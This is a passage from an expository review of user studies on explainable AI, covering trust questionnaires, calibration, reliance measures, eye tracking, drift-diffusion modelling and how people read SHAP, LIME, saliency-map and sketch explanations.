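Baer and colleagues isolated fidelity better by changing only the position of the heatmaps, not their look. They also knew the fidelity exactly instead of estimating it, and their participants could not rely on knowledge of wolves or leaves. But their result comes from an invented AI with a very simple rule. The two experiments also test somewhat different abilities. Colin and colleagues removed the heatmaps before the test, so people had to apply what they had learned about the model, while Baer and colleagues tested whether people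 could use a heatmap in front of them.

### Asking people about trust

Trust questionnaires measure how much people agree with a series of statements. The Human-Computer Trust questionnaire covers whether the system seems reliable and technically competent. It also has sections on whether people understand how to operate the system and whether they feel attached to it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) left out those two sections because its participants used a simple interface for about 15 minutes.

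The Trust in Automation questionnaire measures how reliable, competent and predictable people find a system, as well as their familiarity with such systems and their general propensity to trust them. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people with a higher propensity to trust reported more trust in the AI they used. Researchers can therefore measure this propensity and adjust for it, so that they don't attribute differences in trust to the system when they come from the participants.

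Some studies measure trust with a single question. *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) used one with five answers, from "I distrust the model" (−1) to "I trust the model" (+1), with "I feel ignorant about the model" scored as zero. The question is quick to answer, but a person who knows nothing about a model may not have an opinion halfway between trust and distrust.

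Participants use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to rate whether an explanation was understandable, detailed, complete, accurate, easy to use and helpful. The scale is separate from trust questionnaires, though studies often use the two together. Participants usually have no way to check an explanation's accuracy, so their accuracy ratings show only how accurate it seemed to them.

The timing of the questions affects what they measure. Researchers should measure propensity to trust before participants see the AI, because a bad experience with it could affect their answers. Vereschak and colleagues stress that first impressions matter, and that people need to use a system long enough for their trust to develop. To study how trust develops, researchers need to measure it at least once after the introduction and again after the task. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues asked participants about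 their trust after training and again after the test, and more people leaned towards trusting the AI the second time. If researchers tell participants their final score, they should do so after the last questionnaire, as Spillner and colleagues did. Otherwise the answers may partly reflect how pleased people are with the score.

### Computing trust calibration

High trust is good only if the system deserves it. Trust calibration means how well people's trust matches the system's actual trustworthiness. An average of 3.2 on a five-point scale can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 73%, because the two have no common unit. Researchers can get around this in several ways:

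- Compare systems. Suppose doctors rate a 90% accurate model at 3.8 and a 60% accurate one at 3.6. If heatmaps change these ratings to 4.2 and 2.9, the difference grows from 0.2 to 1.3, and trust follows accuracy more closely.
- Ask for an estimate of accuracy and subtract the true figure. A doctor who thinks an 80% accurate model is right 90% of the time overestimates it by 10 points. Researchers should also average the size of the errors regardless of direction, because estimates of 60% and 100% would otherwise cancel out.
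- Ask for an estimate in each case. If a doctor gives correct outputs an average 85% chance of being right and wrong ones 70%, the 15-point difference shows that she can partly tell them apart. A doctor who answers 80% every time may be right about the model's overall accuracy, but she can't tell which outputs to doubt.

Spillner and colleagues note that calibration is hard to evaluate with a single system that never changes, and that many studies measure over-reliance and under-reliance instead. Measuring reliance is reasonable if the claim is about behaviour, but it does not measure people's attitudes.

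### When stated trust and behaviour differ

Spillner and colleagues asked 298 online participants to judge whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Reported trust correlated only weakly with how often people agreed with the AI (0.25, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). Among those who answered before seeing the advice, the correlation between trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer was also 0.25. People who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust, but they relied on the AI about as much as the others did. The researchers conclude that trust and reliance are distinct and need separate measures.

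The correlation alone is weak support for that conclusion, because 15 decisions give a very rough measure of a person's reliance. If everybody had the same 73% probability of agreeing on each case, their agreement rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with the 12.5 observed. Some cases were presumably easier than others, which reduces the share of the variation due to chance, but the true correlation between trust and reliance is probably stronger than 0.25. The result still shows that a questionnaire can't replace observing behaviour.

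In an experiment by Abbaspour Onari and colleagues, 360 people classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. For each of 20 test mushrooms, they could decide themselves or delegate the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They earned 15 points for a correct decision and lost 10 or 25 points for a wrong one, depending on their group.

People delegated only 35% of the decisions. They were wrong 45% of the time when they decided themselves, while the AI was wrong on 20% of the mushrooms. Delegating everything would have earned an average of 10 points per mushroom with the small penalty and 7 with the large one. At their actual error rate, people who decided alone could expect to gain about 4 points with the small penalty and lose about 3 with the large one. Yet by the end, most leaned towards trusting the AI. How often people delegated was related to the trust they reported afterwards,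 but explained only about 1% of the variation in that trust. Some may have kept the decisions because they wanted to try the task themselves, not because they distrusted the AI.

People can also rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), interviews and think-aloud sessions showed that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. According to the study, this was because social barriers made it harder for students to use the experts' help, so raising trust in the experts would not by itself change whom the students turned to.

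Trust can also fall as understanding grows, as it did for the doctor who noticed the metal clips. A later section describes an experiment with charts of biased models in which the same thing happened.

### Choosing a measure by the claim

Researchers should measure the specific ability, attitude or behaviour they want to make a claim about. For example, a hospital that wants to claim heatmaps help doctors catch a model's mistakes has to test the doctors on cases where the model is wrong.

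| Claim about people | Suitable measure | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They can predict the model's outputs | Forward simulation on new cases, with a group that sees no explanations | Ratings of their own understanding |
| They know how a change would affect the output | Counterfactual simulation, with edits that do and don't change the output | Accuracy on unedited cases |
| They know what the model relies on | A description of the rule, checked against a known rule | Accurate predictions |
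| They can spot the model's errors | Error detection, with false alarms counted | Forward simulation |
| They trust the system | A trust questionnaire, in a task with something at stake | Agreement with the AI |
| Their trust fits the system | Trust at several levels of accuracy, or estimated against actual accuracy | A high average trust score |
| They use advice well | Reliance and decision quality in the real task | Any questionnaire or prediction test |

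Researchers who make a claim about both understanding and reliance need to measure each. For example, to claim that an explanation helps doctors rely on a model more appropriately because they understand it better, researchers would have to show that the explanation improved both understanding and reliance. But the explanation might have improved them separately, so researchers would also need an experiment that changes what doctors understand while keeping the model's advice the same.

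## Tracing how people reach a decision

Suppose the doctor's first answer is "no biopsy", and she changes it after seeing a score of 0.8 and a heatmap. She may have compared the heatmap's red area with the scan, glanced at the red area, or looked only at the score. Her two answers are the same in all three cases, so no measure computed from them can distinguish the cases. Guo and colleagues use a definition of reliance that assumes people consult the AI's recommendation and have a prediction of their own.

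This gap matters most when an explanation has no effect. If doctors studied the heatmap and still made no better decisions, the hospital needs a different explanation, but doctors who never looked at it might ignore a better one too. To find out which happened, researchers can record how long people take, what they say, what they open on the screen and where they look. They can also fit a cognitive model, a mathematical description of the steps that might lead to a decision.

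### Response times and a hidden instruction

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had expected participants in their study to read every AI explanation in detail. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* analyses data from 283 people who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate, saw an AI's suggestion and then decided again. One group got no explanation. The others got feature attributions, shown as colours in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

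In the second round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, although they had passed an ordinary attention check. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came with the easiest case, on which the AI agreed with everybody's first answer, so people had little reason to read further. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because easy cases need less time. People who answered quickly were therefore not careless, and excluding them would have removed many good decisions.

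In a study by Spillner and colleagues, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them. They took 1.9 times as long with the coloured table as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. But a long text takes longer to read even if the reader doesn't think about it. When people with no AI experience read text explanations and disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the extra time did not help them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience were better at telling them apart, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original plan for the study had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

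Researchers can learn more from response times when they can compare them with times for similar decisions made without AI. In *Automated decision aids*, people judged whether aircraft were on course for a conflict. When they gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched decisions without an aid. The advice apparently affected them even though they rejected it, which their final answers alone would not have shown.

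### Thinking aloud and clicking to reveal

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they decide. If the doctor says "the red patch is only the clip, so I'll ignore it", researchers learn her reason, which timing her decision would not reveal. But talking takes attention, and it may make her examine a heatmap she would otherwise have skipped. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the few people who thought aloud mostly preferred a different explanation from those who decided silently. This is weak evidence because the group was so small, but it suggests that researchers should not pool decisions made aloud with silent ones.

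Researchers can ask people to explain their decisions afterwards, when explaining can no longer change them. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors* describes a study in which 13 air traffic controllers watched videos of their own eye movements from a simulated conflict and commented on them. However, people may forget why they did something and give a plausible reason instead.

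A click-to-reveal display hides the heatmap until the doctor clicks on it, and the computer records when she opens it and for how long. This shows on which scans she wants an explanation. Researchers can also show the score first and then the heatmap, recording her answer after each, to separate their effects. But clicking takes effort, so a doctor may not open a heatmap that she would have glanced at if it had been visible. She may also open one without reading it.

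Compulsory checks create the opposite problem by making participants read the explanation. *More Isn't Always Better*, for example, required participants to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted. Such an experiment can test whether an explanation helps people who read it, but not how many people would read it at work.

### Where people look

Eye tracking records attention without requiring a click or a comment. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues used it in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) with 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses). Participants wore eye-tracking glasses while they looked at a shift plan and accepted or declined each of six changes recommended by a computer system. Everyone did this once with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

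| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of gaze on the shift plan | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Median share of gaze on the advice | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Both changes in gaze were statistically significant, while acceptance and confidence hardly changed, so a study that measured only outcomes would have missed the effect of the explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced people's need to check the plan themselves. A simpler reason is that the advice area now contained more text. In both conditions, people spent an average of about 162 seconds looking at the plan, the advice and a list of rule violations combined, so reading the explanations seems to have reduced the time they spent on the plan.

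It is unclear whether that was harmful. The researchers counted how often participants accepted recommendations but did not measure whether their decisions were good, so less checking could have saved effort or let mistakes through. With 16 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect on acceptance. Since participants thought aloud while wearing the glasses, their gaze may have followed what they were saying.

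Gaze also doesn't show whether people understood what they looked at. In another part of the study, the same people saw forecasts of staffing needs with a shaded band, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. They scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at identifying the days that required action. When asked which days had the most and least certain forecasts, they scored only 0.38 and 0.31, although they presumably looked at the bands to answer. The bands still lowered their confidence, which was 3.9 out of 7 with the bands and 5.0 without.

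The recorded comments also needed interpretation. Four researchers sorted them into categories, but their agreement was between 0.44 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below their target of 0.67. Agreement did not improve after they revised the categories, so they worked out a simpler set together.

### The drift-diffusion model

Researchers can get more out of response times by analysing them together with the choices. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for quick choices between two options, treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* points out that a person really makes two decisions, when to respond and what to respond. For a doctor who must accept or reject a recommendation, the steps are:

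1. The total begins at a starting point between two boundaries, "reject" at 0 and "accept" at a. Halfway means no initial leaning. A starting point nearer to "accept" means she favours the advice before considering the case.
2. Evidence moves the total at an average speed and direction called the drift rate, v. Strong evidence for the advice gives a fast drift towards "accept", and ambiguous evidence gives a drift near zero.
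3. Random noise pushes the total up and down on the way, so she may answer differently if she sees the same scan again.
4. She answers when the total reaches a boundary. The further apart the boundaries are, the more evidence she requires and the longer she takes.
5. The model adds a fixed non-decision time for taking in the scan and pressing the button.

In symbols, the total x changes over a short time Δt by

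Δx = vΔt + ε√Δt

where ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Researchers search for the starting point, drift rate, boundary and non-decision time that best reproduce a person's choices and the spread of their response times.

Now take two doctors who both accept 70% of recommendations. One has no initial leaning, but what she sees on the scans tends to support the advice. The other gets no useful evidence from the scans and starts 70% of the way towards accepting. If their boundaries are 6 units apart, the model predicts these times, excluding non-decision time:

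| Doctor | Starting point | Drift rate | Accepts | Mean time to accept | Mean time to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence | 50% | 0.14 | 70% | 8.5 s | 8.5 s |
| Leans towards the advice | 70% | 0 | 70% | 6.1 s | 10.9 s |

The second doctor accepts quickly and rejects slowly because she needs more evidence to reject than to accept. The two doctors need different help, although their acceptance rates alone would suggest otherwise. A clearer heatmap might be enough to improve the first doctor's decisions, but the second needs a reason to examine the scan before she favours an answer.

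A bias towards accepting advice could come from the starting point or from a tendency to interpret evidence in the advice's favour, which would change the drift. Signal detection theory cannot separate these two sources because it takes no account of time. *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* fitted several versions of the drift-diffusion model to find out where such a bias arises.

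Boag and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, stress that valid conclusions depend on a close match between the task and the model. For instance, people must be free to answer as soon as they are ready. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, a delay before the response erased the timing patterns that the model needs. A doctor who spends three minutes going back and forth between a scan and a patient's file is probably not accumulating the single stream of evidence that the model assumes.

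### Choosing between an AI and a human

In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) applied the model to how people choose an adviser. They gave 102 Colombian students 30 imaginary situations, some calling for factual guidance and others for personal. Students moved a slider towards an AI chatbot or a human to show which they would rather ask.

The drift rate was −1.26 for factual questions, towards the AI, and 0.70 for personal ones, towards the human. The starting point was 0.52, almost exactly halfway. The boundary was slightly lower for factual questions (2.94) than for personal ones (3.37). Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that students preferred different advisers because they accumulated evidence differently, not because of an initial bias.

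The study gives weak support for that conclusion. According to the published equations, the drift rate and boundary could vary between situations, but the starting point could not. The model therefore could not show whether students began by leaning towards AI on factual questions and towards humans on personal ones. The correlation between drift rates and slider positions (0.74) is not strong confirmation either, because the researchers estimated the drift rates from choices derived from the same slider responses.

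The timing data were also unusual, with an estimated non-decision time of about 2.4 seconds. Students may have spent part of that time reading or moving the slider. The AI was always on the left. Each student made only 30 choices, whereas the 48 participants in *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty* each completed 400 trials per condition. That study also included a parameter-recovery check, which simulates data from known values and tests whether the fitting procedure finds them again.

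In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), people looked for fractures on X-rays and were given advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human. They took longer over advice attributed to the algorithm, and in the fitted model, this corresponded to boundaries that were further apart, meaning greater caution. This result points to a different part of the process from the earlier one, but the two are compatible because choosing whom to ask is a different decision from judging advice about an X-ray.

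### Inferring reliance without a first answer

When people see the advice from the start, researchers can compare groups with and without advice, as Berger and colleagues did. A model published in 2022 goes further by estimating the answer each person would have given in each case without advice.

In the experiment that tested it, 60 people sorted 256 blurred or distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog or bicycle. They alternated between blocks with and without AI advice, and each picture appeared with advice for some people and without it for others. The researchers used the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each picture's difficulty, and from these they calculated θ, the probability that a particular person would get a particular picture right alone.

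The model assumes that people keep their own answer if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability α. When the AI is right, the chance of a correct final answer is therefore:

P(correct) = θ + (1 − θ)α

Suppose a doctor would be right on 60% of a certain kind of scan by herself, and is right on 80% when she sees correct advice. If α is the share of cases she would have got wrong in which she adopts the correct advice, then 0.80 = 0.60 + 0.40α, so α is about half. This estimate doesn't require her to record a first answer before she sees the advice.

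The researchers let α depend on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of three AIs the person worked with. People switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate. To check these estimates, the researchers had another 75 people record their first answer while doing the task, and their switching followed the same pattern. On average, people's strategies ranked in or near the top 10% of all possible strategies. But the pictures showed everyday objects and people learned the right answer after every trial, so doctors diagnosing rare diseases with delayed results may do worse.

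People can have a high α without weighing the advice. A doctor who forms an opinion and then always defers to the AI has an α of 1, and so does a doctor who copies the AI without looking at the scan. Their answers are identical, so data on answers cannot distinguish the two processes, but response times or eye tracking might.

Later models describe the process in more detail. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) first estimate how people weigh the features of a case without AI, then how AI assistance changes those weights. Their model predicted people's decisions better than the alternatives they tested. *Mix and Match* models several types of people who rely on AI in different ways, instead of one average decision maker. This could matter in a hospital where half the doctors follow every recommendation and half follow none, because a model of the average doctor would fit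 neither group.

Other researchers model how people use an explanation. *CoAX* (2026) asked people how they reasoned when predicting an AI's output, turned their strategies into a model and checked it in a second study. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) simulates people who choose between strategies. When given the feature weights, the simulated users mostly relied on feature attributions for wine quality, but on rough arithmetic for mushrooms. The model selected these strategies, and real people may reach the same predictions in another way.

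Researchers usually choose between such models by how well they fit, with a penalty for each extra adjustable quantity. *Rules or Weights?* compares its model with simpler ones in this way. This method identifies only the best of the models compared, and two models can fit almost equally well while describing different processes. A stronger test is to change something that should affect only one part of the process. If researchers blur the scans, for example, the doctor's drift rate should fall while her starting point stays the same. If the fitted starting point changes instead, the model is probably wrong about the cause of her behaviour.

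## Drawing the reasons for a single prediction

How a person can use an explanation depends first on which question it answers. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.80, an estimated 80% chance of repayment. The loan officer may want to know which facts raised the score, what would have changed it, or which past applicants are similar according to the model. Each common local explanation answers a different question of this kind.

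| Explanation | Question it answers | Usual drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (SHAP) | How much did each feature move this score away from the average? | Waterfall or force chart |
| LIME | Which features matter in a simple model fitted around this case? | Bars to the left and right of zero |
| Saliency map | Which parts of the image affect the score most? | Heatmap over the image |
| Counterfactual | What change to the input would give a different prediction? | The case beside a changed copy |
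| Nearest examples | Which known cases does the model treat as similar? | A row of past cases with their outcomes |
| Ceteris-paribus curve | How would the score change if only this feature changed? | One line chart per feature |

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP applies them to predictions, with features as the players and the score as the winnings.

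Suppose the loan model uses only income and debt. Its expected score is 0.40 with no feature known, 0.60 with income, 0.50 with debt and 0.80 with both. How much income adds depends on whether debt is already known, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Debt first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two averages sum to 0.40, the whole gain from 0.40 to 0.80. With d features, the value for feature i is

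φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of features other than i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Ten features have 1,024 possible sets and thirty have over a billion, so software usually avoids evaluating them all. KernelSHAP estimates the values for any model from a sample of sets, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute them quickly.

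A waterfall chart of the example shows the score on its horizontal axis and starts at the base value, 0.40. At the bottom, a red bar for debt runs right from 0.40 to 0.55. Above it, a red bar for income runs from 0.55 to 0.80, the model's score. A feature that lowered the score would have a blue bar running left. A force chart puts the same bars end to end on one line, with red and blue meeting at the prediction.

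The chart doesn't show how the two features interact. Income alone adds 0.20 and debt alone adds 0.10. Knowing both adds another 0.10, which the method splits equally between them.

The income bar compares the applicant's score when her income is known with her score when it is not. It does not show that earning more, say an extra $5,000, would raise her score by 0.25 or make her more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference. Treating the results as causal effects requires assumptions about how the data arose that researchers rarely state and that seldom hold.

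Even the comparison with "not knowing" is ambiguous, because a model normally needs a value for every feature. One solution is to fill in debts from randomly chosen applicants, and another is to average only over applicants with the same income. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same result only when features are independent.

Suppose a model ignores debt and scores high earners 0.80 and low earners 0.20. The two groups are the same size, and all high earners have low debts while all low earners have high ones. For a high earner, random filling gives income 0.30 and debt 0. The other solution gives each 0.15, because someone who knows only the debt can infer the income. Both calculations are correct. The first describes what the model uses, but it scores combinations of income and debt that never occur.

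### LIME and saliency maps

LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. It then draws the formula's coefficients as bars. The formula approximates the model only near this case, unlike a surrogate for the whole model.

The choice of how near the copies must be can change the explanation. For example, a model's score might jump from low to high at an income of $40,000, and an applicant might earn $60,000. If the copies vary her income by $5,000, the score never changes and income gets no weight, but if they vary it by $30,000, income may get the longest bar.

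For an image, the simplest saliency map colours each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. These maps are often speckled, so SmoothGrad averages the maps from several copies of the image, each with random noise added. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, whose coarse grids record where learned patterns occur in the image. It weights each grid by the score's average gradient across that grid, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image as a soft blob.

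Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from a reference image x′, often plain black, to the actual image x:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The first factor is the difference between the pixel and the reference. With a black reference, every black pixel therefore gets a score of zero, however much it matters. If the finding on a scan is a black area, this map would leave it unmarked.

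### Counterfactuals, examples and curves

To produce a counterfactual, software searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The loan officer might learn that the model would have approved a rejected applicant if her debt had been $3,000 lower. Usually other changes would also work, such as $4,000 more income, and the software's weighting of dollars of debt against dollars of income determines which one counts as smallest. The software also needs a list of features that nobody can change, such as age, or it may propose changing them.

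Software finds nearest examples by searching known cases for those most similar to the new one. For images, it typically compares the network's internal representations instead of the raw pixels, so the results show which images the network represents similarly. A person can then check whether the cases really are alike and what their outcomes were.

A ceteris-paribus ("other things equal") curve shows how the model's score for one applicant changes as one feature varies across its range and the others stay fixed. The officer can see what the score would be at any other debt level. But the curve for debt applies only at this applicant's income, and parts of a curve may describe implausible applicants, such as an 18-year-old with a doctorate.

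### Which charts people understood

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, collected 26 visualisations of local explanations from 20 tools. They classified them by 27 yes-or-no properties, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's effect, whether the chart prints the size of that effect, and whether it includes alternative cases. They then picked six charts that covered most of these properties. Besides SHAP, LIME and ceteris-paribus curves, these included ELI5, which shows a table of contributions in shades of green and red, and Anchors, which gives an if-then rule with examples that do and don't satisfy it.

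The 818 participants, most of them not experts in machine learning, each saw one kind of chart for seven loan decisions. The model was biased: on test data, it recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One of the seven decisions concerned a man and a woman who were identical in every other feature, only one of whom got the loan. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed it towards yes or no. They also answered questions about bias and trust. In the first six surveys, with 438 people, the average scores were:

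| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Comprehension averaged 39.0 for the four charts that explicitly showed the size and direction of each feature's effect, and 23.5 for the two from which people had to infer them. Participants most often named colour as helpful, followed by bars. Few found the base value useful, and some found SHAP's use of red for positive contributions confusing.

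LIME's lead reflects its layout, because the researchers gave the charts the same order and sizes of contributions, taken from SHAP, and did not test LIME's own calculation. The questions also favoured the explicit charts, because the answers were printed on them. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus curves are not meant to show which feature matters most. The curves might have come first if the questions had been about the effect of working five more hours a week.

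People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28). In the researchers' statistical analysis, perceived bias explained this. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Combined, that is a loss of 0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust apart from this.

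Three further experiments changed one thing at a time. The effects below are in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values added to ceteris-paribus curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model, same type of chart | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| More complex chart, same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Kaufman and colleagues report that all these differences are significant, but with about 75 people per group, a difference of 0.20 would not normally be significant. They apparently counted each person's answers to the seven decisions as separate observations. If those answers correlated at 0.5, the design effect would be 4. The gain in comprehension from explicit values and the gain in trust from a fairer model would still be significant, but the gain in trust from a more complex chart would not.

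The loss of trust was a good outcome, because this model deserved less trust. It resembles the case of the doctor who noticed the metal clips. The last experiment's result is more worrying if it holds, because a company could make a biased model look more trustworthy by cluttering the chart. Trust also depended on self-interest, as participants trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan.

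The link between comprehension and trust may not hold for other models. Sex was a visible feature and a familiar source of discrimination. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because it included sex or age. Bias from an unfamiliar combination of features would be much harder to see in any of these charts.

### When saliency maps help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which compared the maps with giving no explanation. The maps helped in 26 of the 47, did harm in 14 and made no difference in 33. These numbers add up to more than 47 because one study could find different effects in different conditions.

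The task accounted for some of the variation. In 37 of the 68 studies, people answered questions about the AI, for instance by predicting its output or detecting a bias. In 27, they answered questions about the image, such as which bird it showed or whether it contained a tumour. Four studies included both kinds of task. Benefits were less common when the questions were about the image.

The maps usually helped people judge the AI only when its prediction was wrong, but usually helped them judge the image only when the prediction was right.

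A likely reason is that people can guess a correct output from the image itself, so they learn something new about the AI from a map mainly when the AI is wrong, for example that it used the background. When the doctor judges a scan, a map for a correct prediction can direct her to a tumour she had missed, but a map for a wrong prediction directs her to the wrong place, and she still has to find the right one herself. Saliency maps may therefore be more useful to a developer looking for faults than to a doctor deciding on a biopsy.

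Results also depended heavily on what researchers compared the maps with. An earlier review that Müller summarises, which covered many types of explanation, found that people given advice with an explanation did better than people working alone, but no better than people given the advice without one. Some studies compared one map with another, which can identify the better map even if neither is useful. The choice of saliency method made little difference, so replacing Grad-CAM with another method is unlikely to make an unhelpful map useful.

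Müller counted studies without pooling the sizes of their effects, and only 53% of the studies reported any statistical analysis. Some of the "no difference" results may therefore come from samples too small to detect one. At least 62% of the studies used laypeople, and 69% used images that laypeople can classify easily, which leaves little room for improvement. Only six studies involved experts in the subject of the images, so Müller's results are weak evidence about experts and are compatible with the benefit found for factory workers and radiologists in the 2024 experiments.

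### Similar cases and sketches

Nearest examples and sketches are two attempts to add what a heatmap leaves out: which features of the marked region matter.

JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three experiments by computer scientists and psychologists in Austria. Participants decided whether mushrooms were edible using an imaginary app that ranked the likely species and gave the probability of each. In the first experiment, with 410 people online, some also saw photographs of the most similar known mushrooms together with a Grad-CAM heatmap. Those who saw them made more correct decisions. A short lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect.

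The researchers repeated the comparison at an arts festival in 2021, where visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms and scanned them with a tablet. Among the 328 visitors with usable data, explanations again led to more correct decisions, but some of the earlier results on trust did not recur. Many visitors said they had mostly looked at the similar mushrooms and found the heatmap hard to use.

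A third experiment, with 501 people, tested the explanations separately, and photographs of similar mushrooms helped most. They may have worked better than a heatmap because people can compare them with the mushroom in question and so check the AI's answer independently. The result fits the earlier calculation on chest X-rays, in which similar cases carried more information about disease than SHAP or LIME scores did.

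The pictures of similar mushrooms seemed particularly effective when they looked reassuring and the AI was right, or looked suspicious and the AI was wrong. People need this match to tell good advice from bad, and a reassuring picture beside a poisonous mushroom could be worse than no picture. The researchers chose the mushrooms and judged for themselves which explanations looked reassuring, so the experiment does not show how often a real app would produce such a match.

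Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, replace the heatmap with a line drawing. For a photograph of a face, their system works as follows:

1. It predicts which facial movements are present, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and from these the emotion.
2. It locates each movement in the photograph with Grad-CAM.
3. It extracts fine lines from the photograph and favours those in the important regions.
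4. It adjusts 24 curved strokes until the drawing resembles both the photograph and the predicted emotion, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

In a timed test, 176 people saw photographs, heatmaps and drawings, mostly for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, and then named the emotion and the facial movements. At 33 milliseconds, they matched the AI's label more often with these sketches, or with simple outline drawings, than with the photograph. With more time, they did best with the photograph. Heatmaps were worst, and seeing them for longer did not help people match the AI's label. But participants saw the heatmaps without the photograph, which is not how people normally use them.

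The test shows that the sketches convey an emotion quickly, but not that they help people judge the AI. They could make judging harder, because the system pulls each drawing towards the predicted emotion. If the AI labels an angry face happy, the sketch may look a little happier than the face did. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues acknowledge that the drawing step goes beyond the original model's computation, and that they did not test whether people could find the AI's errors.

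They also drew sketches over photographs of skin lesions and asked ten laypeople to think aloud while looking for melanoma. Some said that broken lines helped them notice an irregular border, but one found the sketch slower to understand than a plain outline. The system did not use the predicted label to make these drawings, so they are less likely to make a wrong prediction look right.

### Do feature explanations increase harmful reliance?

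An explanation may also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this with 200 online participants, who judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. All of them saw an AI's recommendation, and 102 also saw SHAP explanations. The AI had been right on 98% of test cases, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

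They counted harmful switches, in which a person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The average was one harmful switch per person and 0.6 helpful ones. After the twelve cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far they held it responsible for the decisions. In the fitted model, explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency affected harmful switching in opposite ways:

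| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switching | Effect |
|---|---|
| Through belief in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.22 |
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Total | +0.17 |

Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can help people reject wrong advice, but that this benefit is outweighed when people also credit the AI with competence and responsibility. They recommend safeguards such as warning users that an explanation may be imprecise and reminding them that the final decision is theirs.

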